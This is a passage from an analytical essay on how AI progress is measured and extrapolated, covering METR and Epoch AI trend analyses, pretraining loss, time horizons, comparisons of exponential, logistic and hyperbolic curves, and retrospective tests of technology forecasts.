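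Loss is easier to understand as the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 corresponds to 40%, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%. (These are geometric averages, so a few very bad guesses lower them sharply.) The expectation that going from 40% to 50% would transform what a model can do is based on what happened during earlier falls in loss, not on the arithmetic.

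### The break of February 2026

Two days later, Cotra and Denain published METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two joined straight lines, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls as much in seven months as it did in the four years from 2022 through 2025. The exact ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range was four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

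This break needs careful interpretation because it was estimated from few models and a small held-out sample. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new scheme used fewer, longer tokens, each one would be harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed, but it would not by itself create a fall in 2026.

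A LessWrong user, gw (2026), gave the main rival explanation of the fall in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The user estimated a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for a large training run of three to four months.

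This account fits well with the flat stretch before the break, when, as Mowshowitz observed, loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the sudden fall includes the progress missing from those years, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than either segment. METR's two rates imply an average fall of just under 0.04 a year from GPT-3.5 to late summer 2026, which is less than twice the earlier rate, far short of seven times. If the explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is exhausted, which can be tested on the next few models.

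Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives the delay account some further support. Techkoll reports that METR saw Anthropic's loss fall faster in 2026 too, but that the change was less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If the delay account is right, the change should be smaller at Anthropic, where loss had not stalled. But the account does not explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster at all.

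Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim also pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. One can correct for this, but comparing the raw numbers would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the evidence, with scores from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index:

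| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

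Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would behave if they accepted a limit on loss. A developer could shift its reported loss by changing the training setup or the test format. A limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to gain ability. These objections matter less when loss is used as a historical record, since companies had little reason to manipulate a number they kept private.

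The first objection does affect the record. It also helps explain why loss broke its trend in early 2026 but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, did. In a research note of December 5 on this puzzle, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models differ not only in how well they predict each token but also in how effectively they use a long output. A model that makes good use of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning can solve problems that it could not solve in a short answer, even if it predicts each token no better. Both indices let models write at length, so they capture both kinds of progress together.

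On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly through better use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025, and better prediction contributed more in 2026. The combined gains could rise steadily even though neither contribution did. Supercomputer records had a similar history, with growth coming first from cheaper chips and later from bigger budgets while the overall trend hardly changed. METR presented the idea as a possible explanation in a note that had received less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the four models in the table well, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen to illustrate a point.

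### The problem of scale

Whether ability has grown exponentially depends on the units used to measure it. Length and money have natural units, so "twice as long" and "twice as expensive" have fixed meanings. Nobody knows what it would mean for one model to be twice as capable as another. An ECI score is like an IQ score. On either scale, the step from 130 to 140 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 140 to 150, and a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130.

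The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to illustrate the difficulty. Over thirty years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, while the Elo ratings of the best programs rose linearly. Each doubling of computing power therefore added a roughly fixed number of rating points, as in Vinge's logarithmic rule.

The Elo scale, however, is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Felten's example shows that exponential inputs need not produce exponential gains on the scale people normally use, but it cannot show that progress in chess was "really" linear, because the same progress is exponential when measured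 in odds.

The ECI formula has the same structure as Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents, so its units are already logarithmic. The time horizon is measured in hours. A straight line in ECI and a regular doubling of the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress, and the difference between linear and exponential growth then comes from the scales.

Rescaling an axis can bend or straighten a curve, but it cannot change the order of the models. GPT-4.5 ranks above o3 on loss and below it on AECI, so the two measures must reflect partly different things. For the same reason, rescaling alone cannot reconcile the 2026 break in loss with the steady capability indices.

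Hours of human work are the most meaningful of the three units, since employers pay for them, but difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon, in early 2025. Some of the rapid doubling in those years may reflect the uneven difficulty of the tasks more than improvement in the models.

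## Curve fitting: telling exponential growth from its alternatives

Better units would make the record of AI progress easier to read, but forecasting also requires choosing a curve to extend that record. The main candidates are exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves, which can fit the same data almost equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Three formulas

In these formulas, x is the quantity, t is time in years, and e is about 2.718.

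- Exponential: x = A·e^(rt). The growth rate r never changes.
- Logistic: x = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). The growth rate starts near r and falls toward zero as x approaches the ceiling L. At the midpoint m, x is half of L.
- Hyperbolic: x = C / (T − t). The growth rate rises in proportion to x, and x becomes infinite at the end date T.

Suppose a quantity equals 1 today and is growing by 5% a year. An exponential curve can match both figures, but so can a logistic curve halfway to a ceiling of 2, or a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 20 years.

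| Curve | Next year | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 2 | 1.050 | 1.9 |
| Exponential | 1.051 | 4.5 |
| Hyperbolic, ending in year 20 | 1.053 | no meaningful value |

The three curves' values for next year differ by less than 0.3%, too little for ordinary data to detect. In 30 years, one curve has almost stopped growing, the exponential has more than quadrupled, and the third reached infinity a decade earlier. How far the curves separate depends on the amount of growth rather than the number of years. The exponential doubles just over twice in those 30 years, but a quantity that doubles every two years would grow as much in a little over four.

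### Only the hyperbola has an end date

A literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero, as Felten explained in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. An exponential has a constant doubling time. Moving its starting date only multiplies the whole curve by a constant, so every stretch has the same shape. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, noted in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if Benjamin Franklin had charted exponential progress in 1800, the steep part would have seemed to be just beginning then, as it does to anyone who draws the chart today.

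If growth is hyperbolic, by contrast, people living in different centuries should all calculate roughly the same end date. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that a larger population might grow faster because people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate. They calculated an end date of late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title gives it as Friday, November 13. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

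The curve stayed accurate for more than three decades. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. The curve failed soon afterward. It gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when about 6.1 billion were alive, and its end date has now passed with a little over eight billion. A hyperbola can therefore forecast well for a generation and then fail.

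Felten also thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* supports Christiano with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population grew exponentially at first, then faster than that, and became hyperbolic around 1700. This faster-than-exponential growth ended well before population could approach infinity.

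### When an S-curve becomes visible

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. Call that exponential E. The S-curve then equals

S = E / (1 + E/L)

and its shortfall below the exponential depends only on how large E is compared with the ceiling L.

| E as a share of L | Shortfall of the S-curve | Doublings of E until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
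| 10% | 9% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

When the exponential prediction E is a tenth of the ceiling, the true value is only 9% below E. After E doubles another 3.3 times, the true value is half of E. That takes about 23 months if E doubles every seven months, and 6.6 years if it doubles every two years.

The growth rate does not reveal a ceiling any earlier, because it falls by the same percentages. At 10% of the ceiling, a seven-month doubling time would have lengthened by about three weeks. Nordhaus's doubling times for computing varied from 11 months to more than three years between decades, and variation that large would hide a three-week change. METR (2026) put the usual error in a model's time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. A single estimate with that much error could not reveal an S-curve until the midpoint. A long series of models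 does better because some of the errors cancel, but most of the information about a ceiling still comes from the last few points.

Uncertainty about the ceiling affects the predicted date of the slowdown much less than the predicted final level. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than a forecaster assumes, the predicted final level is too low by a factor of ten, but the midpoint comes only 3.3 doublings later than predicted.

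Physics sometimes sets a limit on growth that can be known without fitting a curve. On the trend described in Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012), transistors would have become smaller than atoms within about 15 years. At the time, industry plans covered two or three more generations of chips, perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. The size of atoms is strong evidence that transistors would stop shrinking, but weaker evidence that computing would stop improving, because engineers can improve it in other ways.

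### Transport and the S-curve objection

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross made the best-known case for expecting a ceiling in *Shaping the future* (2007), which compares computing with transport. According to Stross, nobody before 1800 traveled faster than a galloping horse. Top speed then followed an S-curve, rising most steeply between 1920 and 1950 and leveling off after 1970. Today's airliners are no faster than the first jets. Top speed doubled in less than a decade in the 1930s, but by Stross's count the latest doubling, from the Apollo spacecraft to the Pluto probe New Horizons, took 45 years. People in 1950 expected the future to bring faster transport and largely failed to foresee the growth of computing. Stross thought that computing in 2007 was at roughly the stage transport had reached in the 1930s.

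Frase used this example to criticize Drum and Yglesias. Forecasters of the 1950s had extended the transport trend to flying cars and voyages to other planets, and he argued that the two bloggers were doing the same with Moore's law. Frase still expected technology to advance, but he thought the next disruptive changes would come in areas that nobody was yet imagining, so extending the computing trend would miss them.

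The example shows that a trend can look exponential and then flatten, but it can't be used to predict when. Concorde was roughly 40 times as fast as a galloping horse, a gain of a little over five doublings. By Nordhaus's figures, computing power doubled about 41 times between 1850 and 2006. If technologies generally flattened after five or ten doublings, computing would have stopped improving long before Stross spoke.

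Transport also shows that effects can keep growing after performance stops improving. Alex Harrowell, quoted in *Speed is not the only measure of progress*, replied to Stross that civil aviation became economically and socially interesting only after speeds had leveled off, when cheap flights spread. This fits Stross's own figures, in which the average American traveled about 340 miles a year by rail in 1900 and 16,000 miles by road and air a century later. This helps the near-term argument, because its conclusion about work, wealth and security could still hold after the exponential growth in its first premise ends.

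### Kurzweil's reply: one S-curve after another

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argued that when one method reaches its limit, another takes over, and that the succession adds up to continuing exponential growth. Kurzweil counted five methods of computing in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth. He predicted that it would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would probably come next. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, similarly pictured hardware progress as a line lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Kurzweil later expanded his "cascade of S-curves" into a law of growing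 order that began with the Big Bang.

A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each raises the ceiling by about the same factor. If the intervals lengthen or the gains shrink, overall growth slows. If the intervals keep getting shorter, growth becomes faster than exponential, and Stross thought that overlapping S-curves might resemble a hyperbola. Kurzweil's reply therefore still assumes steady growth, but in the supply of new technologies rather than in a single technology.

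In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) analyze what happens when new S-curves stop arriving. Their theorem concerns the product of several S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially until the first midpoint. Its growth rate then declines as the components level off one by one, and after the last midpoint it stops growing. An observer partway through would have seen rapid growth throughout and could easily mistake it for a permanent exponential.

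Transport speeds rose through a succession of technologies, from railways and cars to propeller aircraft, jets and rockets, but then no faster successor came into ordinary use. Several successful replacements therefore do not guarantee another. The reply that a new technology will continue the trend also cannot be tested unless its defenders say how soon that technology must arrive, because otherwise they can describe any plateau as a pause.

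Kurzweil made his claim of faster-than-exponential growth testable by publishing a formula for the computing that $1,000 buys. He had noticed that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by 2001. To explain this, he assumed that better computers help people design still better ones and that spending on computing grows exponentially. His formula implies a doubling time of one year in 2015 and 11 months in 2022. Coyle and Hampton's figures for those years give 3.7 years for GPUs and far longer for ordinary processors. Kurzweil also allowed for a hundredfold gain from switching to the kind of calculation that neural networks use, but that gain happens only once and cannot keep shortening the doubling time.

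As Kurzweil expected, a new approach took over when older processors stalled, though it was parallel processing on GPUs and not mainly the three-dimensional circuits he had proposed. Progress was slower after the change. His claim that computing would keep advancing after Moore's law ended has held up much better than his claim that successive technologies follow a smooth, accelerating curve.

### Twenty-eight milestones

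Kurzweil also used the history of the universe as support, relying partly on a list of 28 milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled from 13 sources. The list runs from the Big Bang through the origin of life, agriculture and the steam engine to the Internet. Modis found that an S-curve fits the same milestones about as well as an exponential.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) estimates how much complexity each milestone on the list added. It assumes that all the milestones were equally important, and that each one's importance was the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next. The shorter that time, the larger the gain in complexity. Logistic and exponential curves fit the resulting 27 values comparably well, except that the exponential overestimates the most recent one. The logistic curve puts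 the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146, whereas the exponential puts five between 2009 and 2021. Modis saw none of those five arrive and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak.

Modis fitted both curves by milestone number rather than by year, so the exponential in this comparison represents hyperbolic growth in calendar time, which is a stronger claim than exponential growth. Each wait between milestones is less than half the previous one, so the waits add up to a finite time, and infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2022. The curve's failure is good evidence against a Singularity in the early 2020s, but little evidence about whether computing improves exponentially.

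The logistic forecast is also fragile, because its advantage comes mainly from one data point and depends on a judgment of what counts as a milestone. Modis suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields might qualify in 2033. A reader who thinks that the AI of the mid-2020s already qualifies would place the milestone between the exponential and logistic forecasts.

### Eight curves for AI progress

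Testing curves on data that was not used to fit them is fairer than comparing how well they fit the past, because a flexible curve can follow every bump in old data and still forecast badly. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves this way on each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For time horizons it used the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The last column gives the meaning of each curve for the time horizon.

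| Curve | Formula for the score y | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for others | Two constant doubling times |
| Line with an optional break | Slope may change once | Doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Doubling time shortens very gradually |
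| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Doubling time keeps shortening |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Doubling time keeps shortening |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve only to data up to a cutoff, which fell between January 2024 and January 2025 depending on the measure. It used the fit to predict later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each cutoff. It tried four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept only record-setting models and one that kept only the main numbered releases of three companies, and the overall conclusions held in all four. It also checked whether removing individual observations or blocks of days changed which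 curve ranked first.

Every measure except WeirdML V2 accelerated, and for those three, fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace there would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning.

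The study gives good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but much weaker evidence about how it will continue. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. In the long run, the split implies steady growth after one change of pace, whereas a quadratic implies that the pace keeps rising. The split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have known that reasoning models would be the group to separate. If another method arrives, a third line may be needed. Nagy and colleagues raised the same objection to joined exponentials.

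### One data set, several futures

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tests four shapes for the growth of ability over time, using a single statistical model of abilities and difficulties much like the one behind the ECI. The four shapes fit the data from METR's newer task suite almost equally well. However, they give very different dates for when the time horizon will reach one month or 125 years, the latter being a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. The table gives average dates with 95% intervals.

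| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

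The straight line here represents exponential growth in the time horizon, which doubles every 4.3 months. The three rising curves reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, but reach the higher threshold more than two and a half years apart. The S-curve usually levels off before reaching either threshold.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the analysis left out models that predate the newer suite, and expected the full record since 2019 to favor a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author added the older data, and the four shapes still fit about equally well. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR also disputed the post's other claim, that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long. The statistician's model gave horizons twice as long as METR's. The post may have reached a different result because it treated errors in guessed task times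 as real differences in difficulty. This second dispute is about the level of the curve and does not affect the result about its shape.

Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting S-curves. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found a midpoint of June 6, 2025, which had already passed when they published in February 2026. They measured errors in hours, whereas METR uses logarithms. This gives the longest horizons far more influence, so the result depends heavily on a few recent models. They also fitted a version that multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its forecasts were similar to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then diverged as the S-curves leveled off. They offered this version as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and thought that data alone could not rule out either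 view.

Results from newer models are evidence against the simpler version. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. GPT-5, which came out two months after the fitted midpoint, has a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer suite, so the ceiling should have been around seven hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, though its wide interval extended down to six. Nguyen and Fithian found that the increase in METR's chart was still exponential up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. The chart also looked almost the same when they plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into hours, so the conversion did not create the trend. The two-part version is harder to judge because its forecast diverged from METR's only after that chart ended.

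### What the curves imply for a Singularity

The LessWrong author also tried a curve with a finite end date. The analysis started with a range of plausible dates, which informative data would have narrowed or shifted. METR's data hardly changed the range, so whether someone expected an early or late end date beforehand, they would still expect it after seeing the data.

A single change of method can explain the acceleration that Epoch AI measured, so the acceleration does not show that a Singularity is approaching. A Singularity could also be near even if growth had been perfectly exponential, because machines could reach Good's threshold without any earlier change in the curve.

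The near-term argument still justifies confidence in short forecasts, but only if "short" means a small number of doublings. A chip's transistor count doubles about five times in a decade at the usual two-year rate. The time horizon would double about 28 times in a decade at 4.3 months per doubling, and rival curves stay close together for only a few doublings. A forecaster can therefore know roughly what next year's models will do without knowing whether AI progress will level off, continue or accelerate within the decade. Predicting which will happen requires evidence about causes, such as physical limits, spending, and how much AI speeds up the research that improves it.

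## Retrospective tests: how earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasters have extended technological trends for decades, and enough of their target dates have passed to check the results. Statisticians have tested mechanical rules that continue a trend. Researchers have also scored predictions by people, who must judge both what a technology will be able to do and what effects it will have.

### Forecasting from old data

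A hindcast fits a forecasting rule to old data only, then compares the rule's forecasts with what happened next. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made 6,391 such forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The technologies include transistors, memory chips and solar panels, but also milk, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals.

Their model is a random walk with drift:

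y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, or drift, and n is a random shock. When forecasts are based on a fitted straight line, predicted costs return to the line after an unusually expensive year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the current cost. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

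The expected error follows from the model:

normalized squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of years of data, and τ is the lead time, or how many years ahead the forecast looks. The error is measured in logarithms. Farmer and Lafond normalized the squared error by dividing it by the square of each technology's yearly scatter, so that they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones. The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, since a small error in the slope of a line grows with distance. The factor in front allows for estimating the scatter from the same data. With 20 years of data, shocks cause most of the error up to 20 years ahead, and the misjudged drift causes most of it after that.

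The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Shocks tended to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress often preceded another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous one, which changes the bracket (τ + τ²/m) to

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Adjusting a single number, θ, to match the errors gave a value of 0.63, which reproduced their size well at nearly every lead time from one to 20 years. Averaging estimates from the individual cost series gave only 0.25, so the higher value may be making up for other faults in the model.

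### Thirty years ahead

Suppose the cost of a calculation halves every two years, the yearly scatter is 0.2 (the change in a typical year misses the average change by about 20%), and a forecaster has 20 years of data. The table gives one standard error, a margin that should contain the outcome about two times in three. The last column converts that margin into the time the trend would take to change the cost by the same amount.

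| Lead time | Forecast gain per dollar | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, shocks in runs | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–1.4 |
| 10 years | 32-fold | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.2 |
| 30 years | 33,000-fold | 6.2 | 12 | 5.3–7.2 |

A 30-year forecast with an error factor of 12 could easily predict a 33,000-fold gain that turns out to be 2,700-fold or 400,000-fold. This is equivalent to reaching the forecast level about seven years early or late. Relative to the lead time, the timing error shrinks from nearly half at three years to about a quarter at 30. If the process stays the same, distant forecasts of a technical measure are therefore less hopeless than critics of extrapolation suggest. This weakens the near-term argument's main reason for using the trend for ten years and no further.

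The worked case is a little optimistic, because technologies that improve quickly also tend to be erratic. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology that improves this fast would have a scatter of about 0.28, which would raise the 30-year error to about ten years of progress. The 30-year figures also extend the formula beyond the 20 years on which Farmer and Lafond tested it.

The larger question is whether the process behind a trend stays the same. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to 16 years, roughly as expected if each technology's average rate of improvement is constant. Their data contain several breaks in trend, so the measured errors already include the effect of breaks of the usual size and frequency.

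The forecast for computing itself then missed by an unusually large margin. A forecaster in 2005 who extended Nordhaus's average doubling time of 18 months would have expected a dollar to buy about 2,600 times as much computing by 2022. Coyle and Hampton's combined figures imply a gain of only 11- to 31-fold, which the old trend would have produced in five to eight years. With a scatter of 0.2, the miss is about three standard errors, which should almost never happen. With the scatter of memory chips, 0.38, it is under two standard errors, which is unlucky but plausible.

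The sample is another reason for caution. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen reliably over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting decades ago could not have known which technologies would remain. Only four of the 53 are computer or electronic hardware. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the series were long enough to test this well.

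### Moore's law against Wright's law

Moore's law describes costs as falling with time, whereas Wright's law, from a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, describes them as falling with production experience. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever produced cuts the unit cost by a constant percentage, about 44% for transistors and about 23% for solar panels.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws in hindcasts for 51 technologies, nearly the same set as before. The errors were almost identical, and when one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts to compare. The hindcasts also gave it an advantage by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

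The tie has a mathematical cause. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, and cost is inversely proportional to cumulative production raised to a power ω, then cost falls exponentially at the rate ω × r. For transistors, r was about 0.58 a year in logarithms and ω was about 0.85. Their product is 0.49, very close to the observed rate of 0.50. Each year adds only a fraction to the total, so cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production and seldom strays far from an exponential.

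Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if demand changed sharply. For example, if production collapsed, only Wright's law would predict slower progress. Historical series contain too few such episodes to show which law is right. It is also unclear whether greater production lowers costs or lower costs increase production, since cheaper transistors sell in larger numbers. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields in which costs fell exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially. The good record of simple extrapolation comes mostly from industries that kept growing at a steady rate.

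### A list from 1967

Costs are among the easier things to forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. A biographer of Kahn called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to a review by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

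Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge a list of forecast innovations that were supposed to be very likely. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, a poor result.

The British economist John Kay argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had extrapolated the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field in which such a forecaster would have expected too little. Kay suspected that this one extraordinary field had led people to exaggerate how fast the world as a whole was changing.

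Some forecasts failed because they misjudged demand rather than technology. Kay noted that automated grocery and department stores had become technically feasible by 1998, but that people didn't want them.

Albright attributed the trends that lasted to a feedback loop in which falling costs make innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it. This describes computing well and gives forecasters some reason to trust a computing trend more than one in, say, undersea construction. In 1967, though, it would have been hard to tell which fields had such a loop. Transport had been improving for much longer than electronics, and Stross's S-curve objection rests on how abruptly transport speeds leveled off.

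### Kurzweil at ten and twenty years

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made separate sets of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so two lead times can be compared for the same author and method. Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to score the predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had earlier used the book as one of five case studies of AI prediction.

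About half of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were right, which Armstrong thought was pretty good. The 20-year predictions did much worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong reported that 34 assessors reviewed a list of 105 predictions and found more than half strongly wrong.

This is better evidence for preferring short lead times than anything in the cost hindcasts. But part of the decline may come from how people score predictions. A statement about 2019 that comes true in 2024 counts as wrong, although a five-year error over 20 years is about what Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for a technical trend. The later predictions may also have been bolder. Scoring them takes judgment because so many depend on what counts as common or widespread use, a difficulty also present in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

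Hit rates from different lists are even harder to compare. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, most of them for the year ahead, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 scored similarly with ten times the lead time. But forecasters can raise their hit rates by choosing safer questions, so this doesn't show that Kurzweil was the better forecaster.

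### People against simple rules

A tournament puts the same questions to everyone, which removes that problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute analyzed in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

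Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On three standard tests of language models, the experts had assigned probabilities of between 21% and 44% to the scores that models later reached, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

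Both groups erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, where they were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Because the groups' errors ran in both directions, a general correction for optimism or pessimism would not have helped.

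Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. This supports the near-term argument's reliance on extrapolation, although the institute pointed out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, for which simple rules are hard to beat.

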